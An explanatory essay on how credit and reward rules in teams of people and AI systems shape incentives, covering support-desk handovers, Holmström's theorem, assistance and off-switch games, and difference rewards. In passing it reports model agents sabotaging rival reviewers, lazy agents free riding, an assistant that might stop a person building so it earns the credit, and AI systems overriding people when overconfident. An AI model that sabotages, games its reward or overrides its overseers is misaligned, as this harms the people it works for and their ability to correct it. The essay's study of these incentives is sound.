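# Credit Rules in Teams of People and AI Systems, and the Incentives They Create

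## What credit is and why teams of people and AI systems need a rule for it

A credit rule turns a team's result into an amount of reward, pay or recognition for each member. Some credit rules are written into contracts and bonus schemes, and others are habits, such as thanking whoever sent the final version. When a team includes an AI system, the rule affects more than usual, because the same count of successes can train the system, set its vendor's fee and influence the appraisal of the person who works with it. If the count misplaces credit, the system, the vendor and the person may all change their behaviour for the worse.

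In one simple arrangement for customer support, an AI system answers first and a person takes over when it gets stuck. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment with this arrangement, which the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran with 647 workers on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. The AI system began 11,069 chats and finished 35.0% of them alone. In 12.3%, the worker stepped in unprompted. A monitoring algorithm handed over the rest, 44.1% because the question was beyond the system's abilities and 8.6% because the customer had grown frustrated or sceptical.

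Workers finished the chats that changed hands, but they started from a situation the AI system had created. After a technical handover, the chat took 19.1% longer than a comparable chat that a person handled from the start, with no measurable loss in customer ratings. After an emotional handover, it took 40.8% longer, ratings fell by 0.928 points on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem rose by 6 percentage points. Workers also sent fewer messages after an emotional handover and took less initiative in looking for a solution. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of saving these chats. A bad rating therefore combines the effects of the AI system's early mistakes, a late alert and the worker's reduced effort, and nobody can tell from the rating how much each contributed.

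Alibaba had to pay people all the same. For ordinary chats it multiplied a piece rate by a quality coefficient. For chats within the AI system's remit it paid by volume, whether the AI system or the worker had done the work. That is a credit rule, and under it a worker earns as much from a chat that the AI system finishes alone as from one that the worker rescues. (The flat payment can't by itself explain the low effort after emotional handovers, since workers earned it after technical handovers too and tried harder there.)

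### Why a joint result has no obvious division

Some joint work divides cleanly. Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of classmates who split a report into chapters, so that anyone can judge each person's chapter and reward it accordingly. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, the economists Alchian and Demsetz (1972) focused on work that can't be divided this way. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, the weight they load in a day doesn't show how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production, meaning that the members' inputs don't yield separate products that add up to the total. Kling, in *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms*, quotes their judgement that paying people by their contribution is then more expensive "by an order of magnitude" than it is for separable work.

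Finding out what each team member added can be impossible as well as expensive. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a later reply to Alchian and Demsetz, distinguishes cases where this is difficult in practice from cases where it is impossible because the members' inputs create a synergy. Better records help only in the first kind of case. Mill had made the same point in the nineteenth century, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, about causes that are equally necessary to an effect. He compared asking about their shares to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting.

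People and AI systems often work together in this second way. Their work is complementary, meaning that each makes the other's effort more effective. When a person takes over a chat from an AI system, they build on the work it has already done. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history, and Fin, the support agent of the software company Intercom, can add an AI-written summary of what it has tried, as *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes.

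A small invented example makes the problem exact. A support desk receives 100 difficult cases a week. If nobody works on them, none gets solved. The person alone would solve 40, the AI system alone would solve 30, and the two together solve all 100. Write v(S) for the coalition value, which is what a given subset S of the team would achieve without the others:

| Who works | Cases solved, v(S) |
|---|---|
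| Nobody | 0 |
| Person alone | 40 |
| AI system alone | 30 |
| Person and AI system | 100 |

The two solo figures add up to 70. The other 30 cases get solved only because the two work together, and the table doesn't determine who should get credit for them. People at a real desk normally see only the bottom row and have to guess the two above it.

### Training signal, money and standing

What a credit rule hands out can be any of three things, and arguments about credit go astray when people slide between them.

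One form of credit is a training signal, a number that a training procedure uses to adjust a model. Another is money, such as the vendor's fee or the worker's bonus. The third is standing, which covers appraisals, authorship, reputation and next year's budget for more staff or more software. A single event can produce all three. Intercom trained the model behind Fin with methods "grounded in real resolution outcomes", according to VentureBeat. Buyers judge Fin by the share of customer issues it resolves without a person, which VentureBeat reports averages 67%. The same sort of event also triggers a charge, which Fin's published terms set at $0.99 per outcome.

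Standing is the hardest of the three to determine, because it depends on what colleagues believe about who did what, and those beliefs are unstable when AI is involved. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) showed users an analysis of how they and a model had jointly shaped the goals of their work, and the users' ratings of their own contribution shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. AI systems can also change how people on a team are credited relative to one another. In Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University and colleagues warn that an AI tool that tidies up meeting notes may restructure the argument so that credit for an idea passes from one participant to another. Even a perfect log of contributions would not end the dispute. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues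 that such a log is evidence, and that whether help from an AI system should reduce someone's professional credit depends on the norms of the setting.

The three also differ in whether they are limited. A training signal is a number, so a team's designer can give every member the full amount. In the support example, a common reward would give both the person and the AI system a score of 100 for the week, and it does no harm that the scores add up to 200. Money is limited. If the 100 solved cases bring in $100, the desk can't keep paying $100 to the worker and another $100 to the vendor. It needs a divided reward, which splits the result among the members, so one member's gain is another's loss. Most standing is limited too, since a department has one budget and few promotions. Authorship is a partial exception because two co-authors can each list the whole paper, though readers tend to give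 each of them less than full credit for it.

A designer may still choose to divide a training signal, but nothing requires it. Later comparisons between rules will depend on when dividing it is wise. Research on training teams of models often assumes a single reward for everybody, so its conclusions can't be applied to fees and bonuses without further argument.

### How reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) "to make high-reward behaviors more likely" (*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, 2025). For a coding agent, the score typically comes from running tests on the finished repair, and a pass or fail becomes the reward for the entire attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field,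 cites one set-up in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. The credit assignment problem is working out which steps in an attempt earned the reward.

GRPO, a widely used training method, mostly declines to solve it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of the group:

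A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. Every token in an attempt gets the same A, so training reinforces all the tokens in a successful attempt and discourages all those in a failed one, whether or not they deserve it. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts. In a long failed attempt, a single wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it.

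In this formula, halving every reward in the group leaves A unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation halve as well. So, provided nothing else enters the reward, a model that always receives half of the team's result learns the same things as one that receives all of it, though a worker may well feel differently about receiving half the bonus.

In a team, the trainer must work out which member earned the reward, as well as which step. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that when many agents and steps share one final reward equally, the signal reaching each one becomes harder to tell from noise as the record of the work grows longer. The argument is informal, with no proof and no rate at which the signal weakens, but Zhang cites reports of unstable training that fit it. So a shared reward is easy to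 hand out, but it may not teach each member much.

Incentives affect a trained model differently from a worker, who reads a bonus scheme and thinks ahead. Reward in training makes the behaviour that earned it more frequent, whether or not the model reasons about reward. An AI support agent that scored well in training whenever a chat closed will close more chats, even if its written reasoning never mentions the score. A rule adopted after training therefore does not change the model until someone retrains it.

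A credit rule can also affect an AI system in two other ways. A model may find the rule in its instructions and act on it the same day, without any training. Or the rule may influence the vendor, which, unlike the AI system, has a use for the $0.99 fee and decides what the next version is trained to do.

### Free riding, credit grabbing and sabotage

Free riding means contributing less because teammates' work will secure the reward anyway. If the two men loading the truck share their pay, either can lift a little less and lose only part of the money his slacking costs them. Suppose, similarly, that two AI models are trained on a common reward, one to write a plan and the other to solve the problem. If the solver usually succeeds without a plan, an empty plan earns as much as a good one, so training does little to make the planner write good plans. Machine-learning researchers use the term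 "lazy agent" for a team member that ends up contributing almost nothing.

Credit grabbing means raising one's own credit without raising the team's result. A support worker does it by taking over a chat that the AI system was about to finish, so that the solved case is recorded under the worker's name. An AI system could learn to do it if its reward counted closed conversations, because some conversations close when the customer gives up. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trained a support agent and aimed for it to close more conversations without a human operator, but tracked repeat contacts separately because a closed conversation isn't necessarily a solved problem.

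People sometimes claim credit on an AI system's behalf. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reported that on April 16, 2026, a changed default in Microsoft's code editor VS Code began adding a line that named the company's assistant Copilot as co-author of programmers' work, even where Copilot had not helped. The headline conveys that programmers thought their standing was at stake. Microsoft reversed the default in version 1.119, and a reviewer on the VS Code project denied any ill intent, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. A setting added the line, not Copilot, but the credit was just as false as if Copilot had added it.

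Sabotage means reducing what a teammate achieves, or could achieve, in a way that raises one's own credit. A worker who writes the help articles that the AI system relies on could leave out an essential step, so that customers keep needing a person. Language models have done something comparable in simulation. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), 50 model-driven agents submitted papers and reviewed one another's over 10 rounds, and some belonged to rings of five allies. Reviewers outside the rings, running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sabotaged rivals' papers in 12% of their chances in one version of the simulation and 20% in another. Ring members did so in 75% and 80%, respectively. These agents were rivals for acceptance more than teammates, and their instructions stated the payoffs, so the result is evidence about how models respond to a rule they read, and weaker evidence about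 what training on a divided reward would teach them. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found milder sabotage among models competing in a debate, some of which deliberately marked opponents down when asked to review them.

Whether a team has a common reward or divides the reward among its members affects which of these failures to expect. Under a common reward, a member who harms a teammate also reduces its own reward, so it has no incentive to sabotage. It also has no incentive to put in effort when the others would get the same result without it. When members divide a fixed result, a member can gain as much by taking a colleague's share as by earning more.

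### Five rules

Each of the following rules has serious arguments behind it, and each would treat the desk's 100 solved cases differently.

1. Reward the whole team: every member receives the full result as its own reward.
2. Pay the difference each member makes, which is the team's result minus the result had that member been absent or done something fixed.
3. Divide the result by Shapley value, a member's added value averaged over all the orders in which the team could have been assembled.
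4. Credit whoever was closest to the result; in the strictest form, the last-touch rule, all of it goes to whoever acted last.
5. Give credit and responsibility only to people, and treat the AI system as a tool they used, even though its help makes their own work harder to appraise.

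## The case for rewarding the whole team

Under a common reward, no member can gain by hurting the team's result. Members also have no reason to grab credit, because nobody is credited separately. But the rule protects only the result the team measures. If the support desk measures its result by closed chats, both members gain from closing chats too early.

In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2017) consider an employer who knows only some of the actions its workers can take. They prove that an employer who wants a guarantee against the unknown actions should make the members' pay rise and fall together, even if it can measure each member's performance. A tournament in which the worker with the higher output wins a bonus, and a tie splits it, shows how badly a rule without this property can fail. Suppose each worker can also do something the employer hasn't thought of, such as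 claiming a colleague's output, which takes no effort and guarantees a win over anyone who is working normally. If both workers do this, they produce nothing. Neither worker ever does worse by doing it, and the only equilibrium is for both to do it, so the employer pays a full bonus for no output. An employer who knows its team well may find planning for the worst case too cautious, but it seems more reasonable for a team that includes a new AI model, since nobody can list everything the model might do.

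A common reward also requires no estimates. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, compared paying employees a wage only for correct decisions with paying them a share of profit. The first requires the employer to know what each employee decided and should have decided, while the second requires knowing only the profit. With a common reward, the support desk likewise wouldn't have to guess how many cases the person or the AI system would have solved alone. As Groves noted, though, profit sharing doesn't distinguish good performers from poor ones, and everybody shares the loss from one employee's bad decision.

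Rewarding the whole team rewards help even when no record shows who gave it. An AI system that writes a clear summary before handing over a chat may save the worker five minutes. No log will credit the summary for that time, but the saving still shows up in the team's result.

The same goes for admitting that someone else should take over. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) recounts the cyclist Mark Cavendish's complaint that his team spent a day supporting its overall leader when the leader was unwell and Cavendish was strong. A leader whose credit depends on his own placing has a reason to hide a bad day. Groves found the same problem in companies, where a manager rewarded for one division's profit can gain by sending headquarters false information. Under a common reward, an AI support agent would lose nothing by handing over a difficult chat early, before the customer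 became angry.

### When the AI system's reward is the person's own

Assistance games take the common reward further. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person and an AI system act in the same environment and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the AI system's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The AI system starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and learns more by watching what the person does. It doesn't take over the person's desires: if the person wants coffee, its goal is for the person to have coffee.

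A small example from the paper shows how a shared reward encourages a person to teach a robot. The person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers all values equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one paperclip and one staple instead, those two items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the first two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. The team needs no separate bonus for teaching or learning, because both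 already raise the shared reward.

Uncertainty about θ also gives the AI system a reason to let the person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The same arithmetic applies to a support agent considering a refund that has a 70% chance of being worth $10 to the desk and a 30% chance of costing it $20. Issuing the refund immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = $1 on average, and doing nothing is worth $0. If the agent instead proposes the refund to a worker who can tell which case it is, the worker approves the good refunds and blocks the bad ones, so proposing is worth 0.7 × 10 = $7 on average. Because the agent's reward is the desk's reward, the agent gains $6 more on average by asking than by issuing the refund immediately.

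This reason weakens as the AI system becomes more certain. At 99% confidence that the refund is good, acting alone is worth $9.70 and asking a perfect judge is worth $9.90, so asking is worse than acting if the worker decides wrongly in more than about 2% of cases. At 70% confidence, that threshold is about 46%. Overriding the person is sometimes right, as in the off-switch paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. But a system that is wrongly certain would override competent adults for the same reason.

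Asking questions takes up the person's time, so a realistic shared reward has to account for it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines the shared reward as how well the finished task fits the user's intent, minus penalties for the questions the user has to read, the answers they have to write and the wrong actions they receive. The assistant, built on a language model, simulates the answers it might get to a question and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage. Language models played the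 users in these tests, so the results don't show how much questioning real people would tolerate.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant with people. It helped them build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible structures they had in mind. The two players shared a reward of +1 for each block either of them correctly placed or removed, and −1 for each mistake. Participants needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the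 blocks itself.

A shared reward doesn't guarantee that the AI system will understand the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping someone to stack blocks into one of two shapes, A or B. At one stage, only a block at the side helps to build A, while a block at the side or on top is equally good for B. The robot assumes that the person chooses moves as if working alone, so it treats a side block as twice as likely under A as under B. If it starts out 25% confident that the person wants A, seeing a side block raises that to only 40%, and it completes B. It also completes B if it sees a block on top. A person who wants A therefore has no way to get it, although both the person and the robot would have earned more from building A. Their remedy is a robot that expects the person to choose moves partly for what they reveal.

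The shared reward also has to belong to one person. At a support desk, the customer may want a refund that the employer would rather not pay. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI system that serves several people with different payoffs, and warns that each person may have a reason to mislead the system about what they want.

### Holmström's theorem on divided reward

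In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistance game, the bother of answering a question reduces the assistant's reward as much as the user's. Workers on a bonus scheme, by contrast, share the output, but each bears the burden of his or her own effort alone. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that in such a team, if people can observe only the total output, no rule that pays out exactly that output can lead all the members to put in the efficient amount of effort.

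Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the theorem, gives a short derivation for rules that change smoothly with output. Let x be the team's output, e_i member i's effort, v_i(e_i) the cost of that effort to the member, and s_i(x) what the member receives. Effort is efficient when a little more of it adds as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂e_i = v_i′(e_i)

Members compare that cost with the increase in their own pay, so they choose the effort at which

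s_i′(x) × ∂x/∂e_i = v_i′(e_i)

Both equations can hold only if s_i′(x) = 1, which means that each member's pay rises by a dollar when output rises by a dollar. But if the payments always add up to x, their increases must add up to one dollar, so with two or more members they can't each be one dollar.

In a simple example, two workers together produce e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their efforts, and effort e costs a worker e²/2. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to output and its marginal cost is e, so the efficient effort is 1 each. If the workers split the output equally, each gets only 1/2 from an extra unit of effort, so each chooses effort of 1/2.

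| | Effort each | Output | Total cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both workers would be better off if both worked harder, yet neither gains by doing so alone. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further here. With a 90/10 split, output is still 1 but the surplus is only 0.59, because the first worker does nearly everything and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. Larger teams also lose more of the possible surplus. Ten such workers with equal shares would each put in 1/10, for a total surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

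Border's fuller proof shows that cutting pay sharply whenever output falls short would not work either. Suppose output falls $1 below the efficient level. Since nobody can tell who slacked, the rule has to deter every member who might have done it. Near the optimum, each of them would have saved about $1 worth of effort by causing the shortfall, so each must lose about $1 in pay. In a team of ten, total pay would have to fall by about $10, but it can fall by only $1 because the rule has to pay out all the remaining output.

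Holmström's theorem assumes that members work together only once and don't mind risk. Members who expect to keep working together can sustain effort through bonuses that each continues to pay only while the others cooperate, as *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* notes. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that when members are risk-averse, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low, can sometimes bring about efficient effort while still dividing all the output among them.

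### An outsider or a monitor

Holmström's remedy is an outsider who absorbs the difference between what the team produces and what its members receive. In the two-worker example, the outsider could promise each worker 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it doesn't. If one worker puts in an effort of 1, the other does best to match it, because that earns 0.9 at a cost of 0.5, while any less effort earns nothing. The outsider keeps the remaining 0.2 and doesn't need to know who did what.

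This scheme has its own weaknesses. If each worker expects the other to do nothing, neither will try, because reaching 2 alone would cost 2 and earn 0.9. The outsider also profits when output falls short of 2. If output is 1.9, the outsider keeps all of it, so the outsider could secretly offer 1 to either worker to ease off slightly and still come out ahead.

Alchian and Demsetz had proposed a different solution in 1972. One person specialises in watching the others, pays them according to what they put in, and keeps whatever remains. No one has to monitor the monitor, who loses money by letting people slack. Alchian and Demsetz thought this explained why firms have owners. A monitor can be useful even when the result can't be meaningfully divided, because someone who sees one of the two men resting while the other lifts doesn't need to know what fraction of the cargo each has loaded. But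 monitoring takes time and works only as well as the monitor can recognise effort, whereas Holmström's outsider needs to know only the total.

### Why the theorem binds money but not training reward

The contradiction in Holmström's theorem comes from requiring the payments to add up to the result, which training rewards don't have to do. Groves had already noted in a footnote that if one thinks of compensation as "success indicators", the indicators needn't add up to any particular fraction of the organisation's payoff. A designer training two models can set s₁(x) = x and s₂(x) = x, so that each model's reward rises one for one with the result, as efficiency requires.

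This remains true if the designer charges each model for its effort, for instance by subtracting a penalty for every token it generates. With the full result as reward, each model still has an incentive to use the efficient number of tokens. With half the result and the full penalty, it would use too few, exactly as the workers with equal shares do. A designer who divides a training reward can therefore recreate Holmström's problem where it need not arise. (Halving the whole reward, penalty included, would change nothing under GRPO.)

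Vendor fees have to come out of revenue. Suppose a resolved case is worth $3 to the support desk, and the vendor charges $0.99 for it, as Intercom does for Fin. The vendor has a reason to spend up to $0.99 on resolving one more case, even though the desk would gain $3. Paying the vendor the full $3 would solve that problem, but if a worker also deserved the full $3, the desk would owe $6 for a case worth $3.

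The vendor's effort here is largely computing power. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, model an AI agent as maximising its payment minus its computing costs, and concede that this partly conflates the agent with the company that sells it. The assumption is natural for the company. They note that a flat subscription can reward a provider for lowering quality to save costs, while a charge per token can reward wordiness. They also cite a decline in the performance of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort level to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read this as a provider saving money, though users who wanted faster answers may have benefited too.

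Bonuses can be even more constrained. Ishiguro and Yasuda (2018), in *Moral Hazard and Target Budgets*, study employers who fix the total wage budget in advance, whatever the team produces. If the employer divides that budget based only on the team's output, one member's pay can rise with output only if another's falls. The employer can instead judge members individually, but then they compete for a fixed sum. Computing budgets work similarly when a company gives more capacity to the agents that perform best, since tokens that one agent uses are unavailable to the rest. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention a student who accidentally used up an entire course's allowance.

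Rewarding the whole team may still be the best available rule for dividing money, even though it can't be fully efficient. Dai and Toikka prove that, among rules that pay out exactly what the team produces, giving each member a fixed percentage offers the best guarantee when members may have options that nobody anticipated. Equal shares lose a quarter of the surplus in the two-worker example, while a tournament between workers who can steal each other's credit may lose all of it. The fixed-percentage guarantee has value only if the team is profitable enough to survive the remaining free riding.

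The main objection to rewarding the whole team in training is Zhang's, that noise can drown out the signal reaching each member. In a team of fifty agents, one agent's improvement may change the result slightly while the other forty-nine move it up and down for unrelated reasons. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected this kind of problem when a standard training method failed in their Minecraft game. The severity of the problem depends on how fast the noise grows with team size and how often training with a common reward produces lazy agents.

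## The case for paying each member the difference it makes

A difference reward removes much of that noise by subtracting what would have happened anyway. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z_−i)

where z is everything the team did, G is the team's result, and z_−i is the same situation without member i's contribution. The subtracted term is the baseline. It can also describe a team in which member i is present but does something fixed, such as handing every chat straight to the person.

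At the support desk, the person and the AI system together solve 100 cases a week. The AI system alone would solve 30, so the person's difference reward is 100 − 30 = 70. The person alone would solve 40, so the AI system's reward is 100 − 40 = 60. The two rewards add up to 130 because both members get credit for the 30 cases that only their joint work solves. When members can replace each other, the rewards add up to less than the team's output. Two AI systems that could each solve all 100 cases alone would both have a difference reward of 0.

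### Why members can't gain at the team's expense

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) examines how to reward many separately trained agents so that the whole system does well. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) sets out two requirements for these rewards. They should be aligned, so that whatever raises a member's reward also raises the team's result, and learnable, so that members can tell how their own behaviour affects their reward.

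Alignment takes one line to prove. Write the result as G(a_i, a_−i), where a_i is what member i does and a_−i is what everyone else does. Let the baseline be any function B(a_−i) that doesn't depend on a_i. If member i switches from a to a′ while the others carry on as before, its reward changes by

[G(a′, a_−i) − B(a_−i)] − [G(a, a_−i) − B(a_−i)] = G(a′, a_−i) − G(a, a_−i)

The baseline doesn't depend on what the member does, so the member's reward rises by as much as the team's result. If the AI system writes better summaries and the team solves 105 cases instead of 100, the system's reward rises from 60 to 65, given that the person could solve 40 alone. The reward stays aligned with the team's result even if the baseline is wrong. If the desk mistakenly believed that the person could solve 55 cases alone, the system's reward would still rise by 5, from 45 to 50. A common reward is the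 special case where the baseline is zero.

An example from Tumer and Agogino shows how this discourages credit grabbing. Two agents are collecting tokens, one worth 10 and the other worth 5, and agent 1 is heading for the 10. The team collects 15 if agent 2 fetches the 5, but only 10 if agent 2 takes the 10 first. An agent rewarded for the tokens it picks up would take the 10. But agent 2's difference reward is 0 for taking the 10, since agent 1 would have collected it anyway, and 5 for fetching the 5. Similarly, a support worker would earn nothing by taking over a chat that the AI system was about to finish.

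The proof covers one member's change at a time. If an improvement requires two members to change together, neither gains by changing alone, so the team can get stuck, as it can under a common reward.

The proof also requires a baseline that member i can't affect, which is easy to get wrong when members act in turn. Suppose the AI system offends a customer and the worker spends 20 minutes repairing the damage. If the baseline deletes the AI system's messages but keeps the worker's 20 minutes, those minutes cancel out in the subtraction, and the AI system's credit isn't reduced for causing them. In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, Wolpert and Tumer prove alignment for a baseline that holds fixed everything the member's action affected, which here includes the worker's reaction.

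### Separating one member's effect from everyone else's

A common reward is also aligned, so the argument for using difference rewards in training is their learnability. If a team's weekly result is the sum of 100 members' independent contributions, each with a variance of σ², the result has a variance of 100σ², and each member's contribution accounts for 1% of it. A member's difference reward subtracts what the other 99 produced that week, leaving only the member's own contribution, which therefore accounts for all the variation in the reward.

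Members therefore learn much faster under the difference reward than under the common reward. Suppose a member tries a new approach that raises its contribution by σ on average. Under the common reward, a single week's noise is about 10σ, so the member would need to average about 100 weeks of results to reduce the noise to the size of the improvement. Under the difference reward, one week is enough. Tumer and Agogino compare the common reward to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees of a large company can hardly see their own effect on the share price.

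Wolpert and Tumer tested this with a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle about crowding. Each week, 60 simulated agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y agents was worth y × e^(−y/3), which is highest when three agents come, and the team's result was the total for the week. Spreading the agents evenly gives about 3.4. The best possible result, about 6.6, requires three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh.

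Over 100 runs, agents given the common reward did very poorly. Agents whose baseline was staying at home did well, and agents whose baseline was an average of all the possible choices quickly reached the optimum. The common reward was adequate in small groups, but performance fell as Wolpert and Tumer increased the number of agents towards 320.

The formula shows why the difference reward helped. An agent that joins eight others lowers the value of that night by about 0.11, so with the stay-at-home baseline it receives −0.11. Under the common reward, the same loss is mixed with the effects of 59 other choices. The difference reward also requires less information, since the agent only has to know how many came on its own night. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) makes a similar point about computer networks, where a common reward would require telling every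 router the entire network's throughput at each step.

An aligned baseline can still work poorly. Wolpert and Tumer also tried one that compared each agent's choice with attending all seven nights, and with 60 agents it did about as badly as the common reward.

The difference reward doesn't always work best, either. Devlin and colleagues found that it worked better than both a common reward and a selfish one when 100 agents had to distribute themselves along a crowded beach. But when four agents explored a large grid for points of interest, agents rewarded for their own observations did better than those with difference rewards. These agents rarely got in each other's way, so selfishness did the team little harm, and each agent could tell clearly from a selfish reward which of its actions had worked.

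Wolpert and Lawson (2001) found in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* that some slightly misaligned rewards reliably beat aligned ones in simulations with 50 agents, because they gave clearer signals. Such a reward is safer to use with simple agents that have two possible moves than with a capable AI model, which has many more ways to exploit it.

### Choosing the baseline

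Wolpert and Tumer called the best-known version the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never existed. The usual baseline removes the member. The "aristocrat" utility instead compares what a member did with the average of what it might have done, given everyone else's behaviour.

Suppose the AI support agent can hand over difficult chats early or late. With early handovers the desk solves 100 cases, and with late ones it solves 80. The person alone would still solve 40. If the agent currently chooses each option half the time, the average result is 90:

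| Handover | Cases solved | Reward compared with the agent's absence | Reward compared with its average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 60 | +10 |
| Late | 80 | 40 | −10 |

Both rewards are 20 higher for early handovers, so both are aligned. But comparing with the average shows after a single attempt whether a choice was better or worse than usual, while comparing with absence gives a positive reward either way.

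A drawback of using the average, described by Wolpert and Lawson, is that it depends on the behaviour the reward is changing. Once the agent hands over early 90% of the time, the average result is 98 and the two rewards become +2 and −18. Tumer and Agogino avoided this by treating all available actions as equally likely. In their test with 100 simulated rovers collecting tokens, comparing a rover's action with an average action worked clearly better than comparing it with the rover's absence.

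COMA, a method from 2018, brought the aristocrat comparison to teams of neural networks. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, give its formula in roughly this form:

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_c π_i(c) × Q(s, c, a_−i)

Here Q is a learned estimate of the team's total future reward in situation s, a is what all the members did, and π_i(c) is the probability that member i takes action c. The sum is the estimated reward if member i had acted as it usually does and the others' actions had stayed the same.

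COMA depends on an accurate estimate of Q, which is hard to learn because it has to predict all the reward that follows an action. Castellini and colleagues used the immediate reward instead, either calculating it directly or training a network to predict it. They tested teams of 3, 5 and 8 agents in two grid games, with 30 runs of each. In a game where agents had to spread out over landmarks, their method beat COMA and the other methods tested, though its lead narrowed in larger teams. In a chase game, COMA did worse than a simpler method that gave all the agents the same credit.

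They also proved that subtracting their baseline doesn't change, on average, what the agents learn. Intuitively, a baseline that is the same whichever action an agent takes can't favour one action over another. The proof fails when agents see only part of the situation and rely on memory, because an agent's earlier actions then affect its memory and, through it, the later baselines.

Teams of language models offer a more direct way to find the baseline. Zhang notes that difference rewards require either rerunning the task or a model of what would have happened. A team that communicates only in text can often return to an earlier moment, which is hard for a physical robot. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a trainer restores the record up to a given message, substitutes a different one and lets the other models continue from there.

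With four continuations per message, Chen and colleagues' ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 continuations. A separate network trained to predict each message's value had a correlation of only 0.29. Chen and colleagues also point out that deleting a message measures the value of the agent's presence, whereas substituting another message measures how good the original was. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces the remaining noise by using the same random events after the original action and its alternative.

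### Groves and Clarke payments

Economists arrived at the same subtraction while working on a different problem, how to get people to tell the truth. In the companies that Groves studied, a manager could gain by misinforming headquarters. Groves proposed paying each manager the profit of their own division, plus what headquarters expects the other divisions to earn given everyone's reports, minus a constant. Suppose a manager exaggerates to get more staff, which raises the division's profit by $3 million but lowers the expected profit of the others by $5 million. The manager's pay falls by $2 million, the same amount the company loses.

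The constant acts as a baseline, since the manager can't influence it. A manager's pay doesn't fall when a colleague in another division makes a bad decision, as it would under profit sharing, although it still depends on what the other managers report. But this only works if headquarters can estimate every division's profit.

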